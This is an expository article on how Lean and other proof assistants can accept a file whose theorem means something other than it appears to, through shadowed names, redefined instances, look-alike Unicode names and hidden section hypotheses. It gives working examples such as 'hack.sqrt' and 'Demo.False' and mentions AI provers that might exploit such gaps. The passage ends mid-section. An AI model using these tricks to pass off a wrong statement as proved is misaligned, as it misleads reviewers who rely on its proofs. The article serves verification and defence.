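# Shadowed and Redefined Names in Proof Assistants: How a File Can Prove Something Other Than What It Appears to State

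## What a proof assistant checks and what a name refers to

A proof assistant is a program in which users write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. The program checks every proof against the rules of a fixed logic. Examples include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle, Agda and the HOL family. Lean, the main example here, began in 2013 as Leonardo de Moura's project at Microsoft Research. According to the *Introduction* to the Lean Language Reference, the project aimed to combine a small logical core that other people can reimplement with the convenience of automated tools. Mathematicians mostly use Lean with Mathlib, a shared library. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (Avigad, Commelin and colleagues, 2024) puts Mathlib's size at more than 80,000 definitions and 160,000 theorems.

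A definition attaches a name to an object. A theorem has a name too, and it has a statement and a proof:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement is between the colon and `:=`. The proof comes after `:=`, though Avigad and colleagues describe it more exactly as a set of instructions for building a proof. Here the instruction is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which works when both sides of an equation compute to the same value. Longer proofs use tactics, procedures that fill in whole chains of inference. Some tactics are large and complicated programs.

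Users don't have to trust the tactics that build a proof, because the kernel, a small program, checks the finished proof against the statement and rejects it if any step breaks the rules. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a proof checker, therefore counts tactics as untrusted code. A bug in a tactic can make a proof fail, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a wrong proof. Lean's kernel is written in C++, and programmers have independently reimplemented it in Rust and in Lean itself.

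This guarantee applies to the statement the kernel receives, but almost nobody reads the statement in that form. People read the source text, which the proof assistant translates into the full internal expression. This translation is called elaboration, and the file itself can influence it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something in Lean, warns that someone can override the standard definition of the natural numbers, or of the operations on them, and then present a theorem that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem "but which is nothing of the kind".

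### Constants and their full names

Once the kernel has accepted a definition or theorem, Lean stores it in the environment, a table that maps names to declarations. Each entry is a constant with a unique full name. `Nat`, the type of natural numbers, and `Nat.add`, the function that adds two of them, are both constants. Lean never overwrites an entry, according to its documentation of the environment, and the kernel rejects a new declaration whose full name is already taken. Rocq behaves the same way. Its manual lists the error "already exists" for a definition that reuses a name.

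Full names get long, so Lean lets a file group its declarations in a namespace. In an example from Lean's tutorial, a block opens with `namespace Foo` and contains `def a : Nat := 5`. The new constant's full name is `Foo.a`. A writer can shorten this to `a` inside the block, but needs the full name outside it unless the command `open Foo` is in effect.

A short name can come to refer to a new object even though full names are unique. A file that imports the standard library cannot define a second object with the full name `Nat`, but it can define `Foo.Nat`. Inside the namespace `Foo`, `Nat` then refers to the new object. This is called shadowing, and it leaves the library's `Nat` in the table unchanged.

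### From the text 2 + 2 = 4 to the kernel's expression

Lean parses each command in a file, elaborates it, and runs any required kernel checks before reading the next one. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains that the order matters because a command can add definitions, extend the syntax, or change which names the file may use without a prefix. Lean reads the next command in that updated state, so the same line of text can produce different expressions at different places in one file. The steps below show how Lean processes `2 + 2 = 4` near the top of a file with nothing unusual above it.

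The parser turns the nine characters of `2 + 2 = 4` into a tree. Since `+` binds more tightly than `=`, `=` is at the root, with `2 + 2` on one side and `4` on the other. The tree has no mathematical content yet.

Lean then finds the constants behind the names and symbols. Notation declarations in the standard library link `=` to the constant `Eq` and `+` to `HAdd.hAdd`. If the writer had typed `(2 : Nat) + 2 = 4`, Lean would also have to look up `Nat`. Looking up names and symbols is one of the two steps at which a file can change the meaning of a statement without changing its text. The file can shadow a name or declare its own notation for a symbol.

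The numerals also need a type. Lean interprets `2` as the general operation `OfNat.ofNat` applied to a raw number, which can produce an element of many different types. If nothing in the statement determines the type, Lean defaults to `Nat`, as the Lean Language Reference's *Numeric Literals* explains. With Mathlib loaded, `(2 : ℝ) + 2 = 4` is a statement about real numbers, which are defined quite differently.

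At this point `+` stands for an unspecified addition. To find out which one, Lean searches for a type class instance. A type class specifies what must be supplied, such as an operation, and an instance supplies it for a particular type. The class `Add`, for example, requires one operation that takes two elements of a type and returns a third. For `2 + 2`, Lean first finds `instHAdd`, which lets any type with an `Add` instance use `HAdd.hAdd`. It then finds `instAddNat`, the standard `Add` instance for `Nat`, which supplies `Nat.add`. Lean runs a separate search for each numeral, which ends at `instOfNatNat`.

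The choice of instance is the other step at which a file can change the meaning. A file may register new instances, and if several fit, their priority and declaration order determine which one is used. Overloading of this kind is normal and useful. For example, the manual's chapter on numerals defines a type of intervals and registers an instance under which `8` means the interval from 8 to 8.

The result for `2 + 2 = 4`, with every full name written out, is this:

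```
@Eq Nat
  (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat)
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2))
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2)))
  (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 4 (instOfNatNat 4))
```

(The sign `@` means that all arguments appear, including those Lean normally fills in and hides. The expression above still omits some details about the levels of types.) The expression contains seven different constants, none of which is named in the source text.

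The layout follows one that Damiano Testa printed for `2 + 3 = 5` in the online discussion *Eq.refl synthesised terms*, where Pocock (2023) had asked how Lean can accept a proof that never seems to use the 5. Kyle Miller's answer also applies to `2 + 2 = 4`. `Eq.refl _` proves that a term equals itself, with a blank for the term. Lean fills the blank with `2 + 2`, which gives a proof of `2 + 2 = 2 + 2`. The kernel must then check that this is the same statement as `2 + 2 = 4` after computation. It follows `HAdd.hAdd` through the two instances to `Nat.add`, computes 4 with fast built-in arithmetic, and accepts the proof.

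The Natural Number Game, also mentioned in that discussion, is a harmless case of a changed meaning. This tutorial, in which players prove basic facts of arithmetic, defines its own number type, `MyNat`, and weakens `rfl` so that players can't prove 2 + 2 = 4 with it alone. Theorems proved in the game are about `MyNat`, and players know this because the game is about building the numbers from scratch.

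### Why the logic stays consistent

Suppose a file registers an instance named `alwaysFive`, under which the sum of any two natural numbers is 5. After that line, `2 + 2 = 5` elaborates to the same expression as before, but with `alwaysFive` in place of `instAddNat`. The kernel will accept a proof of this statement. That doesn't make the logic inconsistent, because unfolding the definition of `alwaysFive` and computing reduces the statement to `5 = 5`.

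The same replacement is available for every definition. In Lean, the Lean Language Reference's *Definitions* describes a defined constant as a name that stands for a term, and the kernel may put the term in place of the name whenever it compares two expressions. Logicians call an extension of this kind conservative, and *Foundations* (2020) gives the argument for first-order logic. Take any formula A(x) and introduce a new symbol R together with the axiom

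∀x (R(x) ↔ A(x)).

Replacing R with A throughout a later proof turns the new axiom into ∀x (A(x) ↔ A(x)), which is trivially true, and leaves a proof in the old vocabulary. So any statement that does not mention R but has a proof using R already had a proof without it. *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2021) uses the corresponding definition for higher-order logic, the logic of the HOL systems. A contradiction can be stated without R, so if the old system could not prove one, the extended system cannot either.

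This depends on the new name being removable. A function f on the natural numbers with f(n) = f(n) + 1 would give 0 = 1, and unfolding would never remove f. Lean therefore accepts a recursive definition for use in proofs only with evidence that the recursion ends. Without that evidence, it hides the function's body from the kernel. The kernel has separate rules for checking the form of a newly declared type, such as a second `Nat`, which is not strictly an abbreviation. The second `Nat` adds nothing to what can be proved about the first.

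The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* defines axioms as postulated constants, which do not reduce to anything else. If a file declared as an axiom that 2 + 2 = 5 under the standard addition, every proposition would follow, including the library's `False`, the proposition that has no proof. Lean tracks the axioms behind each theorem, so the false assumption would appear in the list that the command `#print axioms` produces. The instance `alwaysFive` adds nothing to that list because it introduces no assumptions.

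The kernel is therefore right to accept the proof, and the mistake is in what a reader believes about it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* makes the same distinction. If the operator allows only Lean's three standard axioms, a correct checker should never accept a proof of the library's `False`. But a minimal checker does not protect against declarations that are logically sound and designed to fool a human reader. The guide's examples are a definition changed so deep in the dependencies that no referee will look at it, and Unicode characters that look like other characters. It calls the problem "somewhat of an open issue" and adds that Lean users' fondness for custom syntax may make it harder to solve.

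### Valid proofs and intended statements

Pollack (1997) drew this distinction before Lean existed. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, he imagined being handed a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked what it would take to believe the theorem on that basis. He divided the problem into two questions: whether the object is a derivation in the claimed formal system, and whether it derives the claimed theorem. Independent checking answers the first question but not the second.

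The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* now makes the same division, separating the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from the question "what does the theorem statement mean". A sentence missing from an earlier version says that Lean can settle whether someone has proved a statement "but not whether it is the intended statement". The manual also explains that the blue double check mark beside a finished theorem in the editor means that Lean elaborated the statement under the syntax and instances of the current file and its imports, and that the kernel accepted a proof of the result. The mark therefore appears even if the file has changed what `+` means.

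The manual also sorts proofs by how much suspicion they deserve. A proof attempt is honest if its goal is to create a valid proof. An honest attempt can contain mistakes and bugs, even in the tactics and commands that the file defines, but not code that clearly serves only to get around the system, such as an option that switches off the kernel's check. Malicious code "goes out of its way to trick or mislead the user", exploits bugs or compromises the system. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious class.

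That last classification makes more sense as a rule about precautions than as a judgment of motives, since a language model may not intend to deceive anyone and many of its proofs will be fine. The manual recommends its strictest check, a comparison with a statement written by a trusted party, wherever a proof might be malicious. Its current version lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases, along with proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes.

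Lean users had been discussing the same problem in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a thread opened by Rute (2025). Violeta Hernández suggested that proving `False` by abusing the compiler is one kind of cheating and proving the wrong statement is another. Timothy Chow wanted people to say which adversary they had in mind. Chow's examples included a state with nearly unlimited resources that promotes a weak cipher, and an AI model that has no malicious intent but is good at smooth talk and at finding and exploiting subtle bugs.

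## New definitions under standard names

A writer who shadows a standard name has to state the theorem where the short name refers to the new object. Whether it does depends on how Lean resolves short names to constants. In some cases, Lean stops with an error instead of picking the new object.

### How Lean resolves a short name

Lean looks for the name in several places, in a fixed order, and stops at the first place with a match. Slightly simplified from The Lean Language Reference's *Identifiers*, the order is:

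1. Bound variables, such as the `x` in `∀ x, x = x`, with the innermost binding first. Variables that the surrounding section declares come after them.
2. Constants in the namespaces that enclose the current line, from the inside out. For the name `x` inside `namespace A.B.C`, Lean tries `A.B.C.x`, then `A.B.x`, then `A.x`.
3. Constants at the top level, outside every namespace, together with constants from namespaces that an `open` command has made available.

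Lean gives top-level constants and opened ones equal priority, though the manual's wording could be read as ranking all top-level constants first. *Opening namespace causes ambiguity* (Fischer, 2024) describes a file with its own theorem `MyLogic.or_assoc`. After `open MyLogic`, the name `or_assoc` produced an error with two possible interpretations, `MyLogic.or_assoc` and `_root_.or_assoc`, where `_root_` stands for the top level. When Fischer wrote `namespace MyLogic` instead, the error disappeared because Lean found a match in an enclosing namespace and stopped searching.

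A variation on an example from The Lean Language Reference's *Namespaces and Sections* shows both outcomes:

```lean
def color := "yellow"
def Forest.color := "green"

namespace Forest
#eval color    -- "green", with no warning
end Forest

open Forest
#eval color    -- error: ambiguous
```

A name from an enclosing namespace takes precedence over one from an opened namespace, even when the `open` command is more recent. In one of the manual's examples, `A.x` and `B.x` both exist, and `x` means `B.x` on a line inside `namespace B.C` that follows `open A`.

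Lean can report a clash only between candidates of equal rank. It elaborates the expression with each such candidate. If exactly one attempt succeeds, Lean uses that candidate and reports nothing. If several succeed, it prints "Ambiguous term" and lists the interpretations. In the manual's example, the namespaces `C` and `D` are both open, `C.x` is a string, and `D.x` is a number. Lean accepts `(x : String)` because only `C.x` has that type.

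Lean's silent choice between definitions by type can cause errors in its own tools. *Bug in `deprecated` linter* (Kudryashov, 2024) gives an example with a deprecated top-level `Implies`, which takes two propositions, and an opened `MyNS.Implies`, which takes a type and two predicates and is not deprecated. Lean correctly chose `MyNS.Implies` for an expression that began `Implies Nat`, but the linter, which warns about outdated names, still reported the name as deprecated.

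### A False that is true

The shortest example of shadowing gives the name `False` to a true proposition:

```lean
namespace Demo

def False : Prop := True

theorem oops : False := trivial

end Demo
```

Here `trivial` is the library's proof of `True`. Lean unfolds `Demo.False`, finds `True`, and accepts the theorem. Someone who sees only the line `theorem oops : False` and a success mark could conclude that Lean is inconsistent.

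A proof of the library's `False` would indeed be a disaster, because the function `False.elim` turns it into a proof of any proposition. Suppose the writer adds this line before `end Demo`:

```lean
theorem zero_eq_one : 0 = 1 := False.elim oops    -- error
```

Lean rejects `False.elim oops` with a type mismatch. When a name contains dots, Lean interprets as much of it as possible as the name of a constant. Since no `Demo.False.elim` exists, `False.elim` refers to the library's function, which needs a proof of the library's `False`, but the theorem `oops` proves a different proposition.

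A cleverer derivation would fail too, and Lean can prove this. The following theorem is also inside `namespace Demo`:

```lean
theorem no_explosion : ¬ (False → 0 = 1) :=
  fun h => absurd (h trivial) (by decide)
```

Suppose `h` derived `0 = 1` from `Demo.False`. Since `trivial` proves `Demo.False`, applying `h` to it would prove `0 = 1`, which the tactic `decide` refutes by computation, so no such `h` exists. The statement of `no_explosion` would contradict the basic law of logic that a falsehood implies everything if `False` had its standard meaning, but under the new definition it means only that `True` does not imply `0 = 1`.

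*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a custom command with a reassuring name secretly declares an axiom, `hello_world`, that asserts the library's `False`. The file then proves `1 = 2`. The axiom report lists `hello_world`, whereas `Demo.False` adds nothing to the report.

### A Nat with one element

A file can also give a standard name to a new type:

```lean
namespace Tiny

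inductive Nat where
  | zero

theorem all_equal (a b : Nat) : a = b := by
  cases a
  cases b
  rfl

end Tiny
```

The command `inductive` defines a type by listing the ways to build its elements. The library's `Nat` has two ways: zero, and the successor of a number already built. `Tiny.Nat` has only zero. The tactic `cases` goes through the possible forms of `a` and then `b`, leaving `zero = zero`, which `rfl` proves. Outside the namespace, the statement `∀ a b : Nat, a = b` is false, with 0 and 1 as a counterexample.

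The same proof works for every equation between two expressions of type `Tiny.Nat`. A writer could therefore "prove" a hard identity in number theory this way, but the file would first have to register addition and numerals for the new type. Otherwise, `a + b` and `(2 : Nat)` produce errors.

The new type affects a statement only where someone has written `Nat`. For example, `2 = 3` remains false inside `namespace Tiny`, because Lean gives a bare numeral the library's type by default, without looking up the short name `Nat`.

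### A square root that does nothing

AXLE is a service from the company Axiom Math that compiles and checks Lean files. Xin and colleagues give an example of a file that compiles but fails the service's stricter check. In condensed form, it looks like this:

```lean
namespace hack
def sqrt (r : ℝ) : ℝ := r
end hack

open hack in
theorem impossible : sqrt 4 = 4 := by rfl
```

The function `hack.sqrt` returns its argument unchanged. Unfolding it reduces the theorem to `4 = 4`, which `rfl` proves. With Mathlib's square root for real numbers, `Real.sqrt`, the theorem would be false, since the square root of 4 is 2.

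AXLE's `verify_proof` tool compares the theorem with a separately supplied statement and rejects the theorem with an error that `impossible` "does not match expected signature". The error message shows the expected type as `√4 = 4`, where `√` is Mathlib's symbol for `Real.sqrt`, and the type found as `hack.sqrt 4 = 4`, where the printed namespace is enough to reveal the substitution.

The file compiles because `hack.sqrt` is the only candidate for `sqrt`. If the file also contained `open Real`, both functions would fit and Lean would report an ambiguity. A writer can avoid this error by stating the theorem inside `namespace hack`, where `hack.sqrt` takes precedence. That would normally change the theorem's full name to `hack.impossible`, but declaring it as `theorem _root_.impossible` keeps the name at the top level, while `sqrt` in the statement still refers to `hack.sqrt`.

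### Shadowing with fewer visible signs

In the `hack.sqrt` example, the line `open hack in` stands directly above the theorem. Other versions of the trick don't need such a line. A declaration with a dotted name enters the corresponding namespace by itself, so two lines are enough:

```lean
def hack.sqrt (r : ℝ) := r
theorem hack.impossible : sqrt 4 = 4 := rfl
```

This behaviour is convenient for library authors, who can write `HotDrink.ofString?` and refer to `HotDrink.tea` as `tea`. Some users would rather not depend on it. *Linter against automatic opening of a namespace* (Dvořák, 2025) proposes a linter that changes the declaration's name and tests whether the whole declaration still compiles. The linter would flag the theorem above because `sqrt` would no longer refer to `hack.sqrt` under another prefix.

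The signs that a name has been redefined can also be in a different file from the theorem. An `open` command lasts until the end of its section, namespace or file, but `export` also affects every file that imports the one containing it. According to Lean's documentation of name resolution, exporting `x` from `A` inside `B` makes `B.x` an alias of `A.x`. An imported file with `export hack (sqrt)` at the top level therefore makes `sqrt` available as a name for `hack.sqrt`, even if the file with the theorem contains neither `namespace` nor `open`.

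Writing `Real.sqrt` instead of `sqrt` doesn't rule out shadowing, because the same search order applies to dotted names. Inside `namespace hack`, `Real.sqrt` refers to `hack.Real.sqrt` if that constant exists. A writer who wants the library's function in every context has to write `_root_.Real.sqrt`.

Even the command `open Real` can refer to the wrong namespace:

```lean
def hack.Real.sqrt (r : ℝ) := r

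namespace hack
open Real
theorem impossible : sqrt 4 = 4 := rfl
end hack
```

Lean also looks up the namespace `Real` from the innermost namespace outward, so it opens `hack.Real` and leaves the library's `Real` closed. Stoll (2024) reports the same behaviour in *open not opening a namespace*. Inside `namespace B.A`, Stoll expected the command `open A` to make the top-level `A.foo` available as `foo`, but it did not.

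The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes a new linter that warns when an `open` command leaves out a namespace the reader might have meant. It gives accidental breakage as the reason for the linter. A file can stop working when a library it imports adds a namespace `A.B`, because `open B` inside `A` then no longer reaches the top-level `B`. According to Lean's documentation, the linter makes an exception for namespaces whose contents are accessible anyway. The linter should catch the example above, but a warning does not stop the file from compiling, and the linter does not check names in the theorem itself.

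#### Reopening a library's namespace

A writer can also put the new object in a namespace that belongs to the library:

```lean
namespace Nat

def False : Prop := True

theorem oops : False := trivial

end Nat
```

The result is the same as with `Demo`. The new constant's full name is `Nat.False`, and `False` refers to it until the line `end Nat`. The Lean manual describes namespaces and files as independent of each other, so any file can add names to any namespace. The prefix `Nat` therefore does not show where `Nat.False` was defined.

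Mathematicians routinely put their own lemmas about natural numbers in `Nat`, so `namespace Nat` looks less suspicious than `namespace hack`. A rule against unfamiliar namespaces would miss a redefinition placed there. The new name can also be used without the `Nat.` prefix wherever `open Nat` is in effect. For `False` this would cause an ambiguity error, because the top level also has a `False` and both are propositions. A name that isn't also defined at the top level or in another opened namespace would cause no such error.

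### What shadowing cannot change

Because full names are unique, a constant that shadows another always has a different full name. Lewis (2024), in *How to fix this?*, tried to define `Vector` at the top level of a file that imported parts of Mathlib and got the message "'Vector' has already been declared". In Lean's *Test "tutorial/121_dup_ind_def"*, part of a public comparison of proof checkers, a definition and a constructor have the same name. Lean's official kernel rejects the file, as do independent checkers such as nanoda and lean4lean.

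Lean's rule against defining the same name twice helps only if the original definition is present. Baliuka (2023), in *Cheating detection in Lean?*, imagined someone claiming a prize for the Riemann hypothesis with a file of perhaps millions of lines, `EvilStuff.lean`, and a short file that imports it and states a theorem of type `RiemannHypothesis`. Baliuka listed redefining `RiemannHypothesis` as one possible trick. Johan Commelin replied that the short file should import both `EvilStuff` and Mathlib, because Lean gives an error if the two define the same name. If the short file imported only `EvilStuff`, and `EvilStuff` did not itself use Mathlib's definition, the redefinition would not cause an error.

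A new name can also merely look identical to a standard one. In the same thread, Jason Yuen declared an axiom of `False` named `prοpext`, whose third letter is a Greek omicron instead of the Latin o in Lean's standard axiom `propext`. Lean treats these as different names, so it accepted the declaration and then a proof of `2 + 2 = 5`. The axiom report listed the new axiom, but the entry looked like the standard one. The same substitution works for definitions, which the axiom report doesn't list at all.

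#### Why = and ¬ keep their meaning

Standard symbols resist shadowing better than words do. Suppose a file gives the name `Eq`, the constant behind `=`, to a relation that always holds:

```lean
namespace Demo

def Eq (_ _ : Nat) : Prop := True

theorem by_name : Eq 2 3 := trivial      -- accepted
theorem by_symbol : 2 = 3 := trivial     -- error

end Demo
```

The name `Eq` refers to `Demo.Eq`, but `=` still refers to the library's equality. Lean implements notation with macros, which are rules that replace one piece of syntax with another. *Beyond Notations* (Ullrich and de Moura, 2020) describes how Lean keeps the names in these rules stable. When Lean processes a macro definition, it looks up each name in the body that could refer to a global constant and attaches the matches to that name. The matches remain attached in later uses of the macro. *Macros* in the Lean Language Reference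 states that Lean does not consider any other global constant for a name with attached matches. The `Eq` in the rule for `=` got its match in the standard library, before `Demo.Eq` existed.

Lean also keeps a macro's variables separate from the user's. In Ullrich and de Moura's example, the notation `const e` stands for `fun x => e`, the function that returns `e` for every input. If a user writes `const x` for some existing `x`, naive substitution would produce `fun x => x`, which returns its input. Lean gives the macro's own variable a distinct internal name, so the result is a constant function as intended. Programmers call macros with these properties hygienic.

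The definition of negation also protects it. The notation `¬ p` stands for `Not p`, which the library defines as `p → False`. That definition already refers to the library's `False` by its full name, so a later `Demo.False` cannot affect it. `no_explosion` above is therefore a real negation even though it is inside `namespace Demo`. Mathlib's `ℕ` is also notation, so `∀ a b : ℕ, a = b` stays false inside `namespace Tiny`.

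A statement can therefore mix old and new meanings. Inside `Demo`, `¬ False` combines the library's negation with the new `False`, so it amounts to `¬ True` and is unprovable. A writer who shadows a name has to check that the intended statement is still true with the new meaning.

Hygiene protects the names inside a macro but not the symbol that triggers it. A file can attach another rule to the same symbol, and Ullrich and de Moura explain that Lean tries the newest rule first by default. Hygiene also does not stop a new instance such as `alwaysFive` from changing what `+` computes.

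### Clashes in honest files

The same rules affect ordinary files. Mathlib has `Real.sqrt` for real numbers, `NNReal.sqrt` for non-negative reals and `Nat.sqrt`, which rounds down, for natural numbers. In a file that begins with `open Real Nat`, `sqrt` can mean either `Real.sqrt` or `Nat.sqrt`. If `x` is a real number, Lean silently interprets `sqrt x` as `Real.sqrt x`, because `Nat.sqrt` does not accept real numbers. Both functions accept `4`, so Lean reports an ambiguity for `sqrt 4`. If the file opens only `Nat`, `sqrt 2 = 1` is a correct theorem about square roots rounded down, although a reader who expects real numbers would call it false.

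Teaching material often has this problem because it rebuilds familiar objects from scratch. Buzzard (2024, *subset_trans*) was writing a game on top of Mathlib and wanted players to use `MySet.subset_trans`. Mathlib has a top-level theorem called `subset_trans`, so the short name became ambiguous. Buzzard asked for a way to disable the top-level name and saw the appeal of putting all of Mathlib in its own namespace. Fischer had asked for much the same thing, and Ruben Van de Velde doubted that Lean allowed it.

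Lean offers more control over names inside a namespace. `open Foo (bar)` makes only `bar` available, `open Foo hiding bar` makes everything except `bar` available, and `renaming` gives a constant a different short name. A library author can also mark a constant `protected` so that opening its namespace does not expose the short name. Jireh Loreaux suggested this in *How to deal with conflicting namespaces*, a discussion that Kolichala (2023) began while Mathlib was moving from Lean 3 to Lean 4. Mathlib had two notions of a primitive recursive function, `Primrec` and `Nat.Primrec`. In the affected file, `Primrec` meant `Nat.Primrec`, and the writer had to use `_root_.Primrec` for the other one.

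Shadowing is hard to forbid outright because a checker that rejected every file with a reused short name would reject a good deal of normal mathematics. The ambiguity error helps honest writers, who find out that a name has two meanings and pick one. It gives little protection against a writer who wants the wrong meaning, since stating the theorem inside the namespace avoids the error.

### Rocq, Isabelle and Agda

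In Rocq, shadowing `False` does not even require a namespace:

```coq
Definition False := True.

Theorem oops : False.
Proof. exact I. Qed.
```

Here `I` is the library's proof of `True`. Rocq treats each file as a module and includes the module's path in the full name of everything defined there. If the file is `Demo.v`, the new constant is `Demo.False`, while the original belongs to the library module `Logic`. The full names differ, so Rocq accepts the definition, and from that line on `False` refers to the new constant. In Lean, the corresponding top-level definition fails because full names don't include the file name.

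Modules inside a file work more like Lean's namespaces. In an example from Coq's *The Module System*, a module `Mod` defines `T`. Outside the module, `Mod.T` works, but `T` produces an error until the command `Import Mod`. Importing a module can also activate its notations. When two imported modules contain the same name, Rocq uses the definition from the later import and reports no ambiguity, so import order can change what a theorem states. Coq's *Basic library files and modules management*, a tutorial that covers name clashes and the order of imports, says that courses often skip the subject and that users usually learn it by running into problems.

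Rocq's output makes the substitution easier to notice. A function in the OCaml package *rocq-runtime*, part of Rocq's source code, finds the shortest version of a name that still refers to the right object. For a constant `Mylib.A.B.x`, it tries `x`, `B.x`, `A.B.x` and the complete path. Once a file defines its own `False`, the short name no longer refers to the library's constant, so Rocq prints the library's constant as `Logic.False`, but it prints the new one as plain `False`.

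Isabelle also qualifies names by file, which it calls a theory. A reply to Lammich on the Isabelle users' mailing list shows that the order of imports can determine which constant a name refers to. In the example, a theory `Foo` defines a constant `foldl` equal to 0, although Isabelle's library has a well-known list function with that name. The name `foldl` then refers to `Foo.foldl` after `imports Main Foo` but to `List.foldl` after `imports Foo Main`. In the comparable case, Lean would consider both constants and either choose by type or report an ambiguity.

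Isabelle's reference manual gives two forms of the command `hide_const`, which takes a constant's name out of use. According to an answer to corny's question on Stack Overflow, after `hide_const (open) f` the short name `f` no longer refers to the constant, but a qualified name such as `A.f` still does. After `hide_const f`, neither works. A hidden constant remains valid in the logic, and Isabelle prints it with the qualifier `??`, according to an older edition of the manual. Library authors use the command to keep auxiliary names out of the way. A writer could also use the form without `(open)` to hide a standard constant and then define another under its name. Later lines in that theory could not refer to the original, even by its qualified name.

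Agda starts a file with almost nothing in scope. Numbers, equality and the empty type all come from imported modules, and many files define their own versions. A reader therefore has to look at the imports before assuming that `ℕ` or `⊥` is the standard one. If two opened modules supply different objects under one name, Agda reports an ambiguity when the file uses the name. The modifier `hiding` leaves a name out of an import, which makes room for a new definition:

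```agda
open import Data.Nat using (ℕ)
open import Data.Unit using (⊤; tt)
open import Relation.Binary.PropositionalEquality hiding (_≡_)

_≡_ : ℕ → ℕ → Set
x ≡ y = ⊤

two-is-three : 2 ≡ 3
two-is-three = tt
```

In Agda, the type `⊤` corresponds to `True`, and `tt` is its proof. Agda programmers normally write equality as `≡`, which is part of an ordinary name, `_≡_`, where the underscores mark the argument positions. In Lean, redefining `Eq` doesn't change the meaning of `=`, because the symbol and the constant are separate. In Agda they are the same name, so redefining `_≡_` changes the meaning of every later `≡` in the file.

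## Variables and hidden hypotheses introduced by sections

The examples so far give a familiar name to a new constant. A variable can take the name too, and Lean checks variables before constants. Lean's `variable` command lets a file state an assumption once for later theorems, much as a textbook chapter may open with "let n be a positive integer" and not repeat it in each theorem. A theorem can therefore have parameters and hypotheses that appear nowhere in its own lines.

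A `variable` declaration stays in effect until the end of the surrounding section or namespace, or until the end of the file if there is none. It does not carry over to files that import this one, so a declaration that affects a theorem is in the same file as the theorem, although it may be hundreds of lines above it.

### Which variables a theorem receives

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.11.0 (2024-09-02)* (2024) gives the rule that Lean now uses. A theorem receives a variable in any of these cases:

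- The statement mentions the variable.
- An `include` command earlier in the section names it, and no `omit` command has since removed it.
- Another variable that the theorem receives mentions it.
- It is an instance parameter, written in square brackets, and every variable it mentions is one the theorem already receives.

The manual's chapter on sections gives an example with a property `p` of natural numbers and three hypotheses about it: `pZero` (p holds of 0), `pStep` (if p holds of n, it holds of n + 1) and `pFifteen` (p holds of 15). The theorem `p_all` states `∀ n, p n`. Because this statement mentions only `p`, Lean adds only `p` to the theorem, and the proof fails because an arbitrary property need not hold of every number. After the line `include pZero pStep pFifteen`, the proof succeeds, and the theorem is the principle of induction with an unnecessary hypothesis about 15.

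Lean warns about `pFifteen` because the proof never uses it. It doesn't warn about `pZero` and `pStep`, without which the theorem would be false. This is sensible for a linter meant to keep statements tidy, but it doesn't help catch a hidden contradiction, because the linter gives no warning when the proof uses the contradiction.

### The rule before September 2024

Lean used to look at the proof as well. If the proof used a variable, the theorem received it, even if the statement never mentioned it. In June 2024 a newcomer called Mr Proof (2024), in *I accidentally proved 2=3*, asked how to detect a fallacy like this one:

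```lean
variable (a : 2 = 3)
theorem proof : 2 = 3 := a
```

Other users replied that the theorem's type was really `2 = 3 → 2 = 3`, so there was no fallacy. Markus Schmaus showed that `#check proof` prints the extra hypothesis, and Vincent Beffara concluded that it is safer not to declare propositions as variables.

The old rule could also include variables that the user did not intend to use. Loreaux (2022), in *bug in included variables*, declared a number `n` and an element `a` of `Fin n`, the type of natural numbers below `n`. The theorem stated `c = c` for another element `c` and had nothing to do with `a`. But its proof split into cases on `n`, which affected everything that depended on `n`, and this changed the theorem's statement by adding `a` to its signature.

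Since Lean 4.11, a theorem's proof no longer affects which section variables are included in its statement. Reasons given in the release notes include keeping the statement independent of the proof and making it possible to check proofs in parallel with later declarations. The change also broke legitimate files. De Frutos Fernández (2024) reported in *Variables not imported* that Lean no longer recognised a hypothesis `hn : 1 < n` in a proof of `0 < n`. Ruben Van de Velde's remedy was to write `include hn in` before the theorem. In that release, the option `deprecated.oldSectionVars` restores the old behaviour locally, so a reviewer of a file from that period should look for it.

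A file with a hidden hypothesis now usually contains the word `include`, but it may not if the writer declares the result with `def` instead of `theorem`. Kyle Miller explained to Gy (2025), in *Variable inclusion defs vs. theorems*, that Lean still searches the whole body of a definition for the variables it uses. With `variable (h : 2 = 3)` in force, `def two_eq_three : 2 = 3 := h` therefore compiles without an `include`. Instance parameters can also add a hypothesis without `include`, as the next example shows.

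### A variable named Nat

```lean
section
variable (Nat : Type) [Subsingleton Nat]

theorem all_equal (a b : Nat) : a = b :=
  Subsingleton.elim a b
end

#check all_equal
-- all_equal (Nat : Type) [Subsingleton Nat] (a b : Nat) : a = b
```

`Subsingleton` is a library class for types with at most one element. The theorem has the same text as the one about `Tiny.Nat`, but in this file `Nat` is a variable standing for an arbitrary type rather than a newly defined type. Because the statement mentions `Nat`, the theorem takes it as an argument, along with the assumption in square brackets, which needs no `include`. The output of `#check` shows that the theorem actually states that any two elements of a type with at most one element are equal.

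The printed line is also the best place to notice the substitution. When Lean printed `hack.sqrt`, the prefix showed that the function was new. A variable has no prefix, but the binder `(Nat : Type)` shows the substitution, since nobody needs to introduce the library's `Nat` as a parameter.

The assumption `[Subsingleton Nat]` weakens `all_equal`, because the library's `Nat` does not satisfy it. Reusing the name `Nat` for a type variable does not by itself make a false statement provable, because a theorem that holds for every type also holds for the library's `Nat`.

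A variable named `False` needs an assumption for the same reason:

```lean
section
variable (False : Prop) (h : False)
include h

theorem oops : False := h
end

#check oops    -- oops (False : Prop) (h : False) : False
```

The hypothesis `h` weakens the theorem from the claim that every proposition is true to the claim that every proposition implies itself. A reader of the theorem would see the binders if the writer put them in the theorem's own header.

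### A contradictory hypothesis

A writer can leave every name with its standard meaning and hide a false assumption instead:

```lean
section
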